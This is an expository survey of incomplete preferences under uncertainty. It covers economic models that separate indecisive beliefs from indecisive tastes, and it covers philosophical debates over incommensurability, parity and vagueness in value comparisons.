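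An agent that has to choose at the higher stakes can use only the beliefs it holds with enough confidence. The worst case for the bet is then 3 million, so it takes the sure 3.5 million. If it instead acts on hunches and uses the narrower range, the worst case is 4 million, so it takes the bet. Hill associates the cautious approach with a governor deciding whether to permit a nuclear plant, and the use of hunches with an entrepreneur following a gut feeling.

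*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, by Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), by contrast, leaves more acts unranked than Bewley's rule does. In the simplest case, the agent prefers a new act to the status quo only if the new act's lowest expected utility exceeds the status quo's highest. For the rain bet and a sure amount, this gives the same preferences as Bewley's rule. But the agent no longer prefers the bet with the 0.5 bonus to the plain bet, because their ranges, 3.5 to 6.5 and 3 to 6, overlap. The bonus would have to exceed 3.

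This seems absurd for someone who can see that the two bets depend on the same weather. Echenique and colleagues intend the model for people who know the range of results each act can have but cannot compare the acts state by state. They apply it to second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true valuation is never worse than any other bid, and an agent with Bewley's preferences can see this by comparing bids in each state. The twofold rule can leave an interval of bids around the true valuation undominated, which could explain why people often don't bid their true valuation.

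A weaker rule than Bewley's requires unanimity only within one group of distributions. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) studies agents that have several sets of distributions and weakly prefer f to g if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in at least one set. With a single set, this is Bewley's rule. If each set contains only one distribution, it is enough for f to do at least as well as g under any one of them. These preferences are complete, but they are not transitive unless there is only one distribution.

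Suppose one adviser puts the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.4, and another puts it between 0.5 and 0.6. If either adviser's approval is enough, the agent weakly prefers a sure 4 to the rain bet on the first adviser's advice, and the rain bet to a sure 5 on the second's. Yet it strictly prefers 5 to 4. Nakamura and Yanagita propose a weak form of transitivity that rules out such reversals between constant acts. They show that it corresponds to a second test, which requires every adviser to have at least one distribution that supports the preference. Under both tests, the agent weakly prefers the bet to sure amounts up to 4, weakly prefers sure amounts from 5 upwards to the bet, and has a gap between 4 and 5.

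Completeness has the opposite effect, because it corresponds to requiring that a preference pass only one of the two tests. An agent that satisfies both completeness and the weak form of transitivity averages an act's net benefits under the two tests. In this example, the bet's break-even value is then 4.5.

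## Separating incomplete beliefs from incomplete tastes

Bewley's agent has settled tastes but unsettled probabilities, while the agent in the multi-utility theorem has settled probabilities but unsettled tastes. Many people have neither settled. A student choosing between law and poetry may not know how each career is likely to go or how to weigh pay against fulfilment. An observer who learns only that the student can't rank two acts can't tell which kind of uncertainty is responsible. A better forecast can help the student rank them if the difficulty comes from beliefs, but it can't settle how to weigh pay against fulfilment.

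### Two tests on one example

Suppose there are two states, rain and dry, and two people. Beth has incomplete beliefs but complete tastes. She puts the chance of rain, p, between 0.3 and 0.6, and she values every outcome at 2 × pay + fulfilment, which makes A worth 9 and B worth 6. Tess has incomplete tastes. She puts the chance of rain at exactly 0.6, and she weakly prefers one option to another only when its expected pay and expected fulfilment are both at least as high.

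An employer offers Beth and Tess two contracts. The law-if-rain contract gives A if it rains and B if it stays dry, and the poetry-if-rain contract gives the reverse. For Beth, law-if-rain is worth 6 + 3p and poetry-if-rain is worth 9 − 3p, so law-if-rain is better only if p is above one half. For Tess, law-if-rain has expected scores of (2.8, 2.2) and poetry-if-rain has (2.2, 2.8). Both women have a gap between the contracts.

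Now the employer offers a choice between A and B, whatever the weather. If an outcome's utility does not depend on the state, a sure outcome has the same expected utility under every probability distribution, because the probabilities of the states add up to one. Unsettled probabilities therefore can't produce a gap between two sure outcomes, so any such gap must come from tastes. Beth prefers A to B, but Tess can't rank them.

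We can also hold tastes fixed and test beliefs. Suppose a bet gives A+ if it rains and A if it is dry, while a lottery gives A+ with a known probability r and A otherwise. Both women prefer A+ to A, so whichever utility function we use, the bet is better than the lottery exactly when the chance of rain is greater than r. Tess can rank the bet against every such lottery, but Beth cannot when r is strictly between 0.3 and 0.6.

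| Comparison | Beth (incomplete beliefs) | Tess (incomplete tastes) |
|---|---|---|
| law-if-rain against poetry-if-rain | gap | gap |
| sure A against sure B | prefers A | gap |
| A+ if rain, otherwise A, against an even chance of A+ or A | gap | prefers the bet |

Someone with Beth's beliefs and Tess's tastes has a gap in every row.

### Confining an agent to one source

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls the two conditions "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes". Bewley's model describes indecisiveness in beliefs. For indecisiveness in tastes, the paper gives axioms for a multi-utility representation of preferences over acts, with a single probability distribution over the states. It also shows that, given Independence and continuity, a partial completeness property characterises the two models jointly. An agent with this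 property may be indecisive in its beliefs or in its tastes, but not in both.

One condition with this effect requires that, for every act, the agent weakly prefers some average of the act's prizes to the act itself. An average here is the single lottery we get by weighting the prizes with a probability distribution over the states. Beth always satisfies the condition, since we can put all the weight on the state where the act gives the prize she likes best. Tess satisfies it too, because averaging with her own probabilities gives a lottery that she finds exactly as good as the act.

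Someone with Beth's beliefs and Tess's tastes does not. The expected pay of law-if-rain may be as high as 2.8 (if the chance of rain is 0.6), and its expected fulfilment may be as high as 3.1 (if the chance is 0.3). For this person to weakly prefer a lottery to the contract, the lottery would need expected scores of at least 2.8 on pay and 3.1 on fulfilment, a total of at least 5.9. But the expected scores of any mixture of A and B add up to 5.

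It is hard to see why rationality would require such a condition. Only two special kinds of agent satisfy it, and we need a more general theory to describe the student who is unsure about both careers and values.

### Sets of probability and utility pairs

The obvious generalisation is to represent the agent by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function. The agent prefers one option to another when it has higher expected utility under every pair. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) developed this idea in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* as a foundation for robust Bayesian statistics, where the aim is to find conclusions that hold across a range of prior probabilities. They start with two people who each maximise expected utility but differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. If the two people rank at least two prizes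 the same way, the only pairs that respect every strict preference they share are their own.

*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) uses an example from earlier work with three outcomes. The worst has utility 0, the best has utility 1, and the third is in between. One adviser puts the chance of rain at 0.1 and the utility of the middle outcome at 0.1. The other puts them at 0.3 and 0.4. A natural compromise would be 0.2 and 0.25.

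Comparing two acts, F and G, shows what goes wrong. F gives a 2.5% chance of the best outcome whether or not it rains, plus a 50% chance of the middling outcome if it rains. G gives a 27.5% chance of the best outcome if it rains and none if it is dry. All the remaining probability goes to the worst outcome.

| Chance of rain | Utility of middling outcome | Value of F | Value of G |
|---|---|---|---|
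| 0.1 (first adviser) | 0.1 (first adviser) | 0.030 | 0.0275 |
| 0.3 (second adviser) | 0.4 (second adviser) | 0.085 | 0.0825 |
| 0.2 (compromise) | 0.25 (compromise) | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| 0.1 (first adviser) | 0.4 (second adviser) | 0.045 | 0.0275 |
| 0.3 (second adviser) | 0.1 (first adviser) | 0.040 | 0.0825 |

Both advisers prefer F, but the compromise favours G. If we instead average the advisers' expected utilities, the result respects everything they agree on, but it no longer consists of one probability distribution and one utility function. If we give the advisers equal weight in this average, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.325 if it rains and about 0.23 if it is dry. These differ because the second adviser thinks rain three times as likely as the first does, so her tastes get three quarters of the weight when it rains and less than half when it is dry.

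The set of pairs therefore contains only the two advisers' pairs, so it is neither convex nor connected. The cone argument relies on separating convex sets, so it can't be used directly. Seidenfeld and colleagues use transfinite induction to extend the agent's strict preferences step by step while preserving the other axioms, and they describe the incomplete preferences by the complete ones that extend them.

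Even then, a strictly state-independent utility function may not exist. Suppose an agent has all the strict preferences that the two advisers share, and also strictly prefers the middling outcome to a 0.1 chance of the best one, and a 0.4 chance of the best one to the middling outcome. The first adviser is indifferent in one of these comparisons and the second adviser in the other, so neither adviser's pair fits the agent. Only the averages strictly between the two pairs still fit, and their utilities all depend on the weather. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore settle for "almost" state-independent utilities, where, with high probability, the value of a lottery varies between states by no more than some small amount.

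### Why the usual state-independence axiom is too weak

Nau avoids the problem of missing endpoints by starting from a closed weak preference, with finitely many states and outcomes. The cone argument then gives a closed convex set of functions v(s,c), where v(s,c) is what receiving outcome c in state s contributes to expected utility. We can separate probability from utility only if v(s,c) is a product, p(s) × u(c).

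In the standard theory, Anscombe and Aumann's state-independence axiom guarantees this. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers one constant lottery to another given some event with positive probability has the same preference given any other event. For a complete agent, the axiom ensures that the single function v is a product. Nau proves that for an incomplete agent, it ensures only that at least one function in the set is a product. The axiom extends preferences from one event to others, and an agent with many gaps in its preferences may have few to extend.

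His example has three states. An act X gives the worst outcome in state 1, the middling outcome in state 2 and the best outcome in state 3. The agent thinks each state has a probability of at least 0.1 and weakly prefers X to a 0.5 chance of the best outcome. It also has two more complicated preferences, which together imply that X's value exceeds 0.5 by at least as much as each of these changes would add:

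- in state 1, replacing the middling outcome with a 0.9 chance of the best one;
- in state 2, replacing a 0.1 chance of the best outcome with the middling one.

If the middling outcome has the same utility in every state, that utility is either below 0.9 or above 0.1, so at least one of the changes is a gain and X must be worth more than 0.5 (at least 0.564, by Nau's calculation). But if the middling outcome has a utility of 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, neither change is a gain, and X may be worth exactly 0.5. The usual axiom does not rule this out, because it applies only to direct comparisons between constant lotteries, and the agent's preferences about the middling outcome also involve X.

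Nau's stronger axiom also applies to these preferences. Suppose a preference still holds after we mix in a pair of constant lotteries that take effect only if event E occurs. The axiom then requires the preference to hold when the lotteries take effect only if another event F occurs, provided that we reduce their weight enough to allow for the lowest probability the agent thinks possible for E and the highest for F. In the example, applying the axiom once raises the lower bound on X from 0.5 to 0.54, and with repeated applications the bound approaches 0.564. With the stronger axiom, a set of probability and utility pairs represents the preferences exactly.

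Seidenfeld suggested a different repair, which Nau discusses: the agent must adopt the opposite preference whenever the axioms forbid a preference in one direction. The agent in the example cannot weakly prefer a 0.54 chance of the best outcome to X without violating the axioms, so it would have to prefer X. Nau replies that the purpose of dropping completeness is to let an agent have neither preference. His reply seems right about preference but less satisfactory when the agent has to choose, since no single probability distribution with a state-independent utility function would support taking the 0.54 chance.

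*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* encounters the same problem when outcomes come from quantum measurements. Even if the agent's overall preferences are state-independent, each utility function need not be, so separating probabilities from quantum states requires a stronger assumption. The paper treats separately whether a set of utility functions exists, what form each function takes, and which combinations of probabilities and quantum states fit the preferences.

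### Independent sets of beliefs and tastes

*Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) starts from strict preference and gives two axiomatisations of models with many probabilities and many utilities. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, use a version with a set of probability distributions and a separate set of utility functions. The agent strictly prefers f to g exactly when f has higher expected utility for every pairing of a distribution with a utility function from these sets.

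This requires more agreement than a set of pairs does. Combining each adviser's probabilities with the other's utilities gives the last two rows of the table. The preference for F then disappears, because G is better when the chance of rain is 0.3 and the middling outcome is worth 0.1. Whether those combinations belong in the set depends on what the set describes. If it describes a committee of two, neither member holds them. But if it describes one person who is unsure about the weather and, for unrelated reasons, about how good the middling outcome is, that person has no reason to leave them out. Nau had remarked in 2006 that this representation arises naturally when someone assesses probabilities and utilities independently, but that it lacked a compelling axiomatic basis.

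The model includes Beth and Tess as special cases, and Galaabaatar and Karni give new axiomatisations of both. The set of utilities reduces to a single function when strict preference between constant acts is negatively transitive, meaning that if the agent prefers x to z, then any third option y is worse than x or better than z. Tess violates this condition, since she prefers A+ to A but B is neither worse than A+ nor better than A. This is mild sweetening, used here as a test for incomplete tastes. The set of probabilities reduces to a single distribution when beliefs are complete.

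Riella (2015), in *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty*, derives both the combined model and the model with complete beliefs from weak preference. With complete beliefs, the prizes can form any compact metric space, such as all sums of money up to a maximum. The combined model requires a finite set of prizes, as in every earlier axiomatisation. This restriction is awkward for finance, where payoffs are usually real numbers. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) assumes the combined representation and uses it for pricing. *Multiple tastes and beliefs with an infinite prize space* (Hara and Riella, 2023) studies the infinite case. Borie, in *Expected Utility in Savage's Framework without the Completeness Axiom*, obtains the combined model in Savage's setting, where acts lead directly to outcomes rather than to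 lotteries, and allows more freedom in the choice of outcomes.

### Preferences as desirable gambles

Statisticians had meanwhile developed a theory of imprecise probability that starts from gambles rather than preferences. A gamble yields a gain or loss of utility in each state, and the theory describes an agent by the set of gambles the agent finds desirable. The set is coherent if it contains every gamble that can gain and cannot lose, excludes the gamble that always yields zero, and contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. A coherent set is therefore a convex cone, much like the cone of approved changes.

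Zaffalon and Miranda (2017), in *Axiomatising Incomplete Preferences through Sets of Desirable Gambles*, prove that the two theories are equivalent whenever the agent has a worst act. Suppose the agent strictly prefers f to g. We list how much probability each prize gains or loses in each state when we move from g to f. These changes sum to zero within each state, so we can delete the entry for the worst prize without losing information. The remaining entries form a gamble on state-prize pairs. Moving probability from the worst prize to any other is an improvement, which matches the requirement that gambles with no possible loss be desirable.

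In this form, an expected utility function becomes a joint probability distribution over states and prizes, and state-independence means that the two are statistically independent. For an incomplete agent, state-independence means that a set of such independent distributions generates the preferences, a condition known in the other theory as strong independence. This gives another explanation of why sets of pairs are not convex, since an average of independent distributions need not be independent. For example, if we pick one of two differently biased coins at random and toss it twice, the tosses are independent for either coin but correlated overall, because heads on the first toss suggests a coin that favours heads.

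Zaffalon and Miranda consider the traditional form of state-independence too strong and propose weaker ones. They also show that one condition, applied to states or to prizes, covers both complete beliefs and complete tastes. Earlier work had used different axioms for the two.

### Measuring the two kinds of incompleteness

Karni and Vierø turn the two tests into measurements. To measure incomplete beliefs about an event, they compare a bet on it with lotteries that have the same two prizes. They find the lotteries that the agent neither prefers to the bet nor ranks below it, and measure the width of the range of their winning probabilities. For rain, the width is 0.3 for Beth and 0 for Tess. In the model with separate sets, it equals the difference between the event's highest and lowest probabilities, regardless of the prizes or the agent's tastes.

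To measure incomplete tastes, they take a lottery over sums of money and find the sure amounts that the agent cannot strictly rank against it. A risk premium is the lottery's average payoff minus one of these sure amounts, so the width of the range equals the difference between the highest and lowest risk premiums. For small risks, this width is proportional to the largest difference in risk aversion among the agent's utility functions. A third measure, of overall incompleteness, applies the same procedure to a bet on an event.

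Suppose a bet pays $100 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and the probability of rain is p. The bet is worth the same as a sure $100p if utility equals the amount of money, but a sure $100p² if utility is the square root of that amount.

| Beliefs about rain | Utility functions | Sure amounts the agent cannot rank against the bet | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | amount only | $30 to $60 | $30 |
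| 0.6 | amount and square root | $36 to $60 | $24 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | amount and square root | $9 to $60 | $51 |

The two sources interact, so the overall width of $51 is not the sum of the other two. The overall width also depends on the stakes, because larger stakes make the bet riskier, but the belief interval has a width of 0.3 at any stakes. In a simple portfolio problem, Karni and Vierø find that greater incompleteness makes investors slower to respond to changes in security prices and makes their holdings harder to predict.

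### What stays unidentified when utility depends on the state

All of this assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state. Suppose Cara is certain that the chance of rain is one half, and she ranks prizes the same way in any weather. But she hasn't settled how much prizes matter to her when it rains compared with when it is dry. The ratio could be anywhere from 3/7 to 3/2. Multiplying the even odds of rain by this ratio gives odds from 3:7 to 3:2, which correspond to probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6. If Cara otherwise shares Beth's utility function, the two have the same preferences over every pair of acts. The measure of belief incompleteness is therefore 0.3 for both, even though only Beth's beliefs are incomplete.

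Cara also satisfies the state-independence axiom, because once it is raining, the importance of rain-day prizes affects all of them equally. Nau therefore calls the attribution of state-independent utilities "ultimately arbitrary and untestable". Seidenfeld and colleagues make the same point about Savage's theory. To call p the agent's probability, we must assume that outcomes have constant value, but we cannot express this assumption in terms of preferences over acts.

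The test for incomplete tastes is more robust. Cara still ranks all sure outcomes, so a gap between sure outcomes still indicates incomplete tastes as long as the state affects only how much the prizes matter to the agent. The test fails when the state also changes how the agent ranks the prizes. Someone who wants an umbrella if it rains and sunglasses if it is dry may be unable to rank the two just because the forecast is unclear. An observer can detect this case by asking which item the person would want if it rained, but no preference between acts distinguishes Cara from Beth.

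Pairwise preferences also leave open which probabilities between the extremes belong in the set. Beth would rank every pair of acts the same way if she considered only 0.3 and 0.6 possible, and nothing in between. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* shows that choices from larger menus distinguish any two sets of probabilities when the utilities are known.

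Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, tries to recover beliefs by enlarging the set of states with a variable that the agent has no stake in once the original state is fixed. For example, if it rains, Cara may not care what a barometer in another town showed that morning. Her bets on the reading, given rain, then reveal her conditional beliefs about it, because prizes matter equally to her whatever the reading was. Tsakas shows that such conditional beliefs are enough to identify beliefs about the original states. The method depends on finding a suitable variable and on the further assumption about tastes that the agent has no stake in it.

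*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) disputes two claims that it describes as the prevailing view: that choices can reveal beliefs only when the agent can influence which state occurs, and that every model of belief is equally exposed to the problem of state-dependent utility. *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility* (Hill, 2019) gives a model of uncertainty-averse preferences that allows for imprecise beliefs, imprecise tastes and state-dependent utility together, and still separates beliefs from tastes in a principled way.

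## Incomparability, parity and vagueness as accounts of a gap

Suppose a student knows exactly how a career in law and a career in poetry would turn out and still cannot rank them. The student may be right, because neither career is better, or may be failing to see that one is. A gap in an agent's preferences therefore does not settle how the options compare in value.

Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, calls the state of having a gap "ambivalence". This psychological state is distinct from any belief about the options' values, though it may correspond to one. Someone can have a gap while suspecting that one option is better, or lean towards one option while believing that neither is better. Claims about value also need a respect in which things are compared, such as creativity or goodness as a career. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, allows this respect to be just a list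 of everything relevant to the comparison.

### The small-improvement argument

Mild sweetening, which separates a gap from indifference in an agent's preferences, also supports an argument about value. Take the job in law (A), the slightly better version of it (A+) and the life of poetry (B), and compare them as careers:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

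If A and B were equally good, premise 2 would make A+ better than B, which contradicts premise 3. So A and B are not equally good, although neither is better. The argument leaves open whether some other relation holds between them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, revised by Andersson and Hsieh (2025), distinguishes incommensurable options from incomparable ones. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. They are incomparable if no positive value relation holds between them. A positive relation, such as "better than", describes how two things are related, while a negative one, such as "not worse than", describes only how they are not related.

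The argument was first made about preferences and only later about value. R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. An agent's own report is good evidence for the premises when they concern its preferences, but when they concern value, a sceptic can reply that one career is better and we don't know which. Some philosophers go further and hold that our language or concepts rule out incommensurability, for instance because logic guarantees that, of any two things, one is at least as good as the other.

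Chang answers the sceptic with a case about taste. A cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than a cup of jasmine tea, and a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. You know everything relevant, and you have authority over what tastes better to you. The case is convincing, but "tastes better to you" is very close to a preference, so the case is weak evidence about careers.

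Her more general version assumes only that one extra dollar of salary cannot turn a worse career into a better one. The career in law is better than the one in poetry if its salary is high enough, and worse if its salary is low enough. Since no single dollar takes it from worse to better, there must be a salary at which it is neither. The two careers cannot be equally good at that salary either, because then fifty cents less would make law worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a one-dollar raise would turn the worse career into the better one.

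### Incomparable or on a par

Joseph Raz called the possibility of improving one option without making it better than the other "the mark of incommensurability". Rabinowicz (2009) points out in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that Raz did not think the mark was always present. Two options can be incommensurable even though everything better than one happens to be better than the other, as with A and C when A+ is the only other outcome.

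Raz did not distinguish incommensurable from incomparable options, and he offered a reason why some options should be incomparable. People feel indignant when offered money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought that refusing to rank companionship against money is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. He did not take the indignation to show that companionship is worth more than money, because people who give up companionship for money would then be acting against reason. His account may explain why a gap between companionship and money is stable, but it doesn't obviously extend to law and poetry, where nobody is insulted by a comparison.

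Chang accepts the small-improvement argument and denies that its conclusion amounts to incomparability. The step requires what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways for two things to be comparable. She argues for a fourth, parity, with a chaining argument:

1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative.
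2. Imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, who is very bad. Each is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect and otherwise the same.
3. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is clearly more creative.
4. Between two very different things, a small change in a single respect cannot replace comparability with incomparability.
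5. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the next one up, and so on to Michelangelo.

If Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable and none of the three usual relations holds, some other positive relation must hold.

The weak point is step 4. Each small change may seem harmless while many of them add up to a loss of comparability, just as removing single grains eventually destroys a heap. Elson (2014) claims in *Heaps and Chains* that the argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with" in this way, and that Chang's defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine it. Henrik Andersson objects in *Parity and Comparability* (2016) that the principle may beg the question. If no small change affects comparability in either direction, then someone convinced that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable can run the series downwards and should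 conclude that Mozart and Talentlessi are incomparable too. That is absurd, so this person will reject the principle rather than accept parity.

Chang limits the principle to comparisons that balance one consideration against another. Suppose nobody can compare your well-being with mine, so that one state is better than another only if it is better for one of us and worse for neither. States with well-being (10,9) and (9,10) are then incomparable, but raising your 9 to 10 in the second state makes it better than the first. The agent in the running example uses a rule of the same kind. A law job scoring (4,1.99) has a gap with C, at (2,2), while a law job scoring (4,2) is better than C. By Chang's standard, this agent's gaps represent incomparability. Parity better describes an agent who trades pay against fulfilment at rough exchange rates.

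### Vagueness in "better than"

Perhaps "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. This would explain a gap without incomparability or a fourth relation. Both Rabinowicz and Broome (in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, 2022) use a theory of vagueness in which a vague word has many acceptable sharpenings, or ways of making it precise. A claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

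Suppose that, across the sharpenings of "better career", a unit of pay is worth from half a unit to two units of fulfilment. A law job with a fulfilment score of 1 is then worse than B, at (1,4), on every sharpening if it pays less than 2.5, and better on every sharpening if it pays more than 7. Between 2.5 and 7, the ranking depends on the sharpening. A pays 4, and a rise to 4.5 improves it but leaves it in this range.

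On this view, premises 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument are indeterminate rather than true, so the argument proves nothing about A and B, an objection made in *The small improvement argument* (2008). On each sharpening, A is better than B, worse than B or equally good, so it is definitely true that one of these three relations holds, although it is indeterminate which.

Broome distinguishes this "soft" incommensurateness from the "hard" kind, in which A is definitely not better than B, definitely not worse and definitely not equally good. He once argued that the hard kind cannot exist, using what he called the collapsing principle: if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The idea is that Y has an advantage if it may be better and X cannot be.

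Suppose law jobs paying from 3 to 6 are in a zone of hard incommensurateness with B, and the upper edge of the zone is vague, so that it is unclear whether a law job paying 7 is better than B. B is definitely not better than the job paying 5, and the job paying 7 definitely is, so B is definitely not better than the job paying 7. Since the job paying 7 may be better than B, the collapsing principle implies that it definitely is. This contradicts the assumption that the case is unclear. Since "better" surely has vague edges, we must reject the hard zone. Rabinowicz notes that even this would exclude only cases that are definitely incommensurable.

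Erik Carlson and Elson have both offered counterexamples to the principle. In Carlson's, which Rabinowicz reports, Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers except that Alf has rhetorical skill, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes anyone a better philosopher. Beth is definitely not better than Alf, but it does not follow that Alf is definitely better. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, concludes that the principle is "either false or empty". His example, as Broome retells it, is a traveller who prefers large countries to all others but does not otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large, and definitely worse than China, which requires France to be definitely not large.

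Broome now accepts that the principle is not always true, though he thinks Elson's traveller is contrived and that the principle may hold in ordinary cases. These counterexamples also leave part of his position intact, because the options in them are at worst equally good. Rabinowicz gives a case that would be more damaging. Many people think that, across a range of levels of well-being, creating a person with a moderately good life makes the world neither better nor worse. At the vague upper edge of that range, adding the person definitely does not make the world worse, but it is unclear whether it makes the world better or leaves the two worlds incommensurable. This case is persuasive only if one already accepts that there is such a range.

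Broome's newer argument concerns gradation. As the pay in law rises from 3 to 6, law seems to compare more favorably with poetry. Vagueness explains this, since a better-paid law job is better than poetry on more sharpenings. In a hard zone, all these jobs have the same standing, because each is definitely not better and definitely not worse than poetry. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, because the gradation could have another source.

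Chang's main objection to the vagueness account is that a coin toss can settle a borderline case of a word like "bald" but not a hard comparison. If Herbert is borderline bald and Jack must sort him into the "bald" or "not bald" pile, Jack can toss a coin. If Jill puts him in the other pile, they don't really disagree. But if Jack ranks Mozart above Michelangelo and Jill refuses to, each can give arguments, and a coin toss would not answer the question. Chang concedes that there may be another kind of vagueness whose borderline cases are open to argument, but says its defenders would need to explain it. Her objection is strong against treating "better" like "bald", but weaker against the view that the exchange rate between pay and fulfilment is itself open to argument and has no determinate value.

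### Value as a set of permissible rankings

Rabinowicz's model allows for parity, incomparability and vagueness at once. He starts from the view that being better means being what one ought to prefer. Joshua Gert had noticed in 2004 that norms have two strengths, requirement and permission, which allows for more than three value relations. Rabinowicz describes value by the set of all permissible preference rankings, each of which is a preorder that may contain gaps. *Value Relations* (2008) develops the account more fully.

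| Relation between x and y | Pattern in the permissible rankings |
|---|---|
| x is better | all prefer x to y |
| equally good | all are indifferent |
| on a par | some prefer x to y, and some prefer y to x |
| incomparable | all have a gap |
| weakly incomparable | at least one has a gap |

A single ranking can contain any one of four attitudes to x and y: a preference for x, a preference for y, indifference or a gap. For each pair, at least one attitude must be permissible, which gives fifteen possible combinations of permissible attitudes. Parity covers the four combinations in which both preferences are permissible, since indifference and gaps may or may not be permissible as well. Rabinowicz doubts that many things of the same kind are strictly incomparable. His best candidate is a parent forced to choose which of two children will live, where it may be impermissible either to prefer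 one child or to be indifferent.

Rabinowicz's model undermines the argument by Bales and colleagues that anyone who holds two goods to be incommensurate will have incomplete preferences. They set aside the distinction between parity and incomparability, but in the model only incomparability requires a gap in preferences. If careers in law and poetry are on a par, preferring either is permissible, so an agent can recognise the parity and still have a complete ranking. This result depends on Rabinowicz's view that preferences are dispositions to choose. If preferring law meant judging it better, nobody who knew that the careers were on a par could prefer one.

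According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johan Gustafsson has objected that Chang's argument for a fourth value relation, if sound, would also apply to preferences. Rabinowicz would then need five attitudes instead of four.

### What one preorder leaves open

A set of permissible rankings closely resembles a multi-utility representation, because unanimity produces the strict comparisons in both. But a multi-utility representation as a whole describes one agent's preferences, while each ranking in Rabinowicz's set, on its own, fully describes preferences that an agent could permissibly have. The running example shows how much the resulting preorder leaves open.

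| Permissible rankings | A and D | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| only the agent's own ranking, gaps included | A is better | incomparable |
| rankings by every positive weighting of pay and fulfilment | A is better | on a par |
| all of the rankings above | A is better | on a par and weakly incomparable |
| one ranking by pay and one by fulfilment | A is at least as good, but neither better nor equally good | on a par |

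The first three sets produce the same six cases of "better" and the same nine pairs in which neither option is better. Someone who knows only that preorder cannot tell whether A and B are incomparable, on a par or a case of vagueness. If we treat the positive weightings as sharpenings of "better" instead of permissible preferences, the same six pairs are definitely ranked and the other nine are indeterminate. It is then definitely true that one of A and B is better or they are equally good, whereas this claim is false if the weightings are permissible preferences.

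In the last row, A and D tie in the ranking by pay. Rabinowicz counts A as better than D only if every ranking places A higher, which is also Evren's condition for strict preference, so A does not count as better. Rabinowicz concludes that the usual definition of "at least as good as", as "better or equally good", is wrong.

Carlson argues in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness* that parity can be defined using betterness alone. If so, comparing two options with other options might show whether they are on a par, even when comparing them only with each other does not. But betterness is the same in the first three rows, so any such definition must classify all three alike and therefore differ from Rabinowicz's classification of at least one.

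Rabinowicz represents vagueness along with parity by letting it be indeterminate which rankings are permissible. Suppose a unit of pay may definitely count for as much as two units of fulfilment, but it is indeterminate whether the lowest permissible rate is 0.6 or 0.4. The law job paying 7 is better than B at any rate above 0.5. If the lowest rate is 0.6, the job is better than B, and if it is 0.4, the two are on a par, so it is indeterminate which relation holds. A is better than B only at rates above 1, so A and B are definitely on a par.

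Intervals are too simple a structure to represent parity. Gert gave each item an interval of permissible strengths of preference, and the natural rule is that one item is better than another if its whole interval lies higher. A+ is better than A, so the bottom of A+ must be above the top of A. A is not worse than B+, so the top of A is at least as high as the bottom of B+. B+ is better than B, so the bottom of B+ is above the top of B. B is not worse than A+, so the top of B is at least as high as the bottom of A+. The bottom of A+ would therefore be above itself. Chang proves that intervals fail in *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005), and Rabinowicz also rejects them.

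### What the difference means for choice

If choosing an option is justified only when it is at least as good as every alternative, no choice between incommensurable options is justified. Economists such as Amartya Sen therefore propose maximality, which requires only that no alternative be better. Raz reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks incommensurable options each have reasons in their favour. Chang disagrees because she thinks a choice is justified only by a positive relation between the options. If A and B are on a par, an agent may be justified in choosing either, but if they are incomparable, neither choice is justified. If it is indeterminate how they compare, it may be indeterminate what the agent may choose.

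Qizilbash (2002), in *Rationality, comparability and maximization*, gives a formal analysis of parity and of what James Griffin called rough equality. The analysis yields two slightly different notions of "at least as good as", and Qizilbash claims that parity does not support replacing optimality with maximality. The claim makes sense if the wider notion includes items on a par. On the menu {A, B}, each option is then at least as good as the other, so both are optimal and there is no need for a weaker rule. However, mild sweetening makes the wider relation intransitive. If every gap is a case of parity, the options that are optimal in the wider sense are exactly the maximal ones. The two rules recommend different choices only when some options are incomparable.

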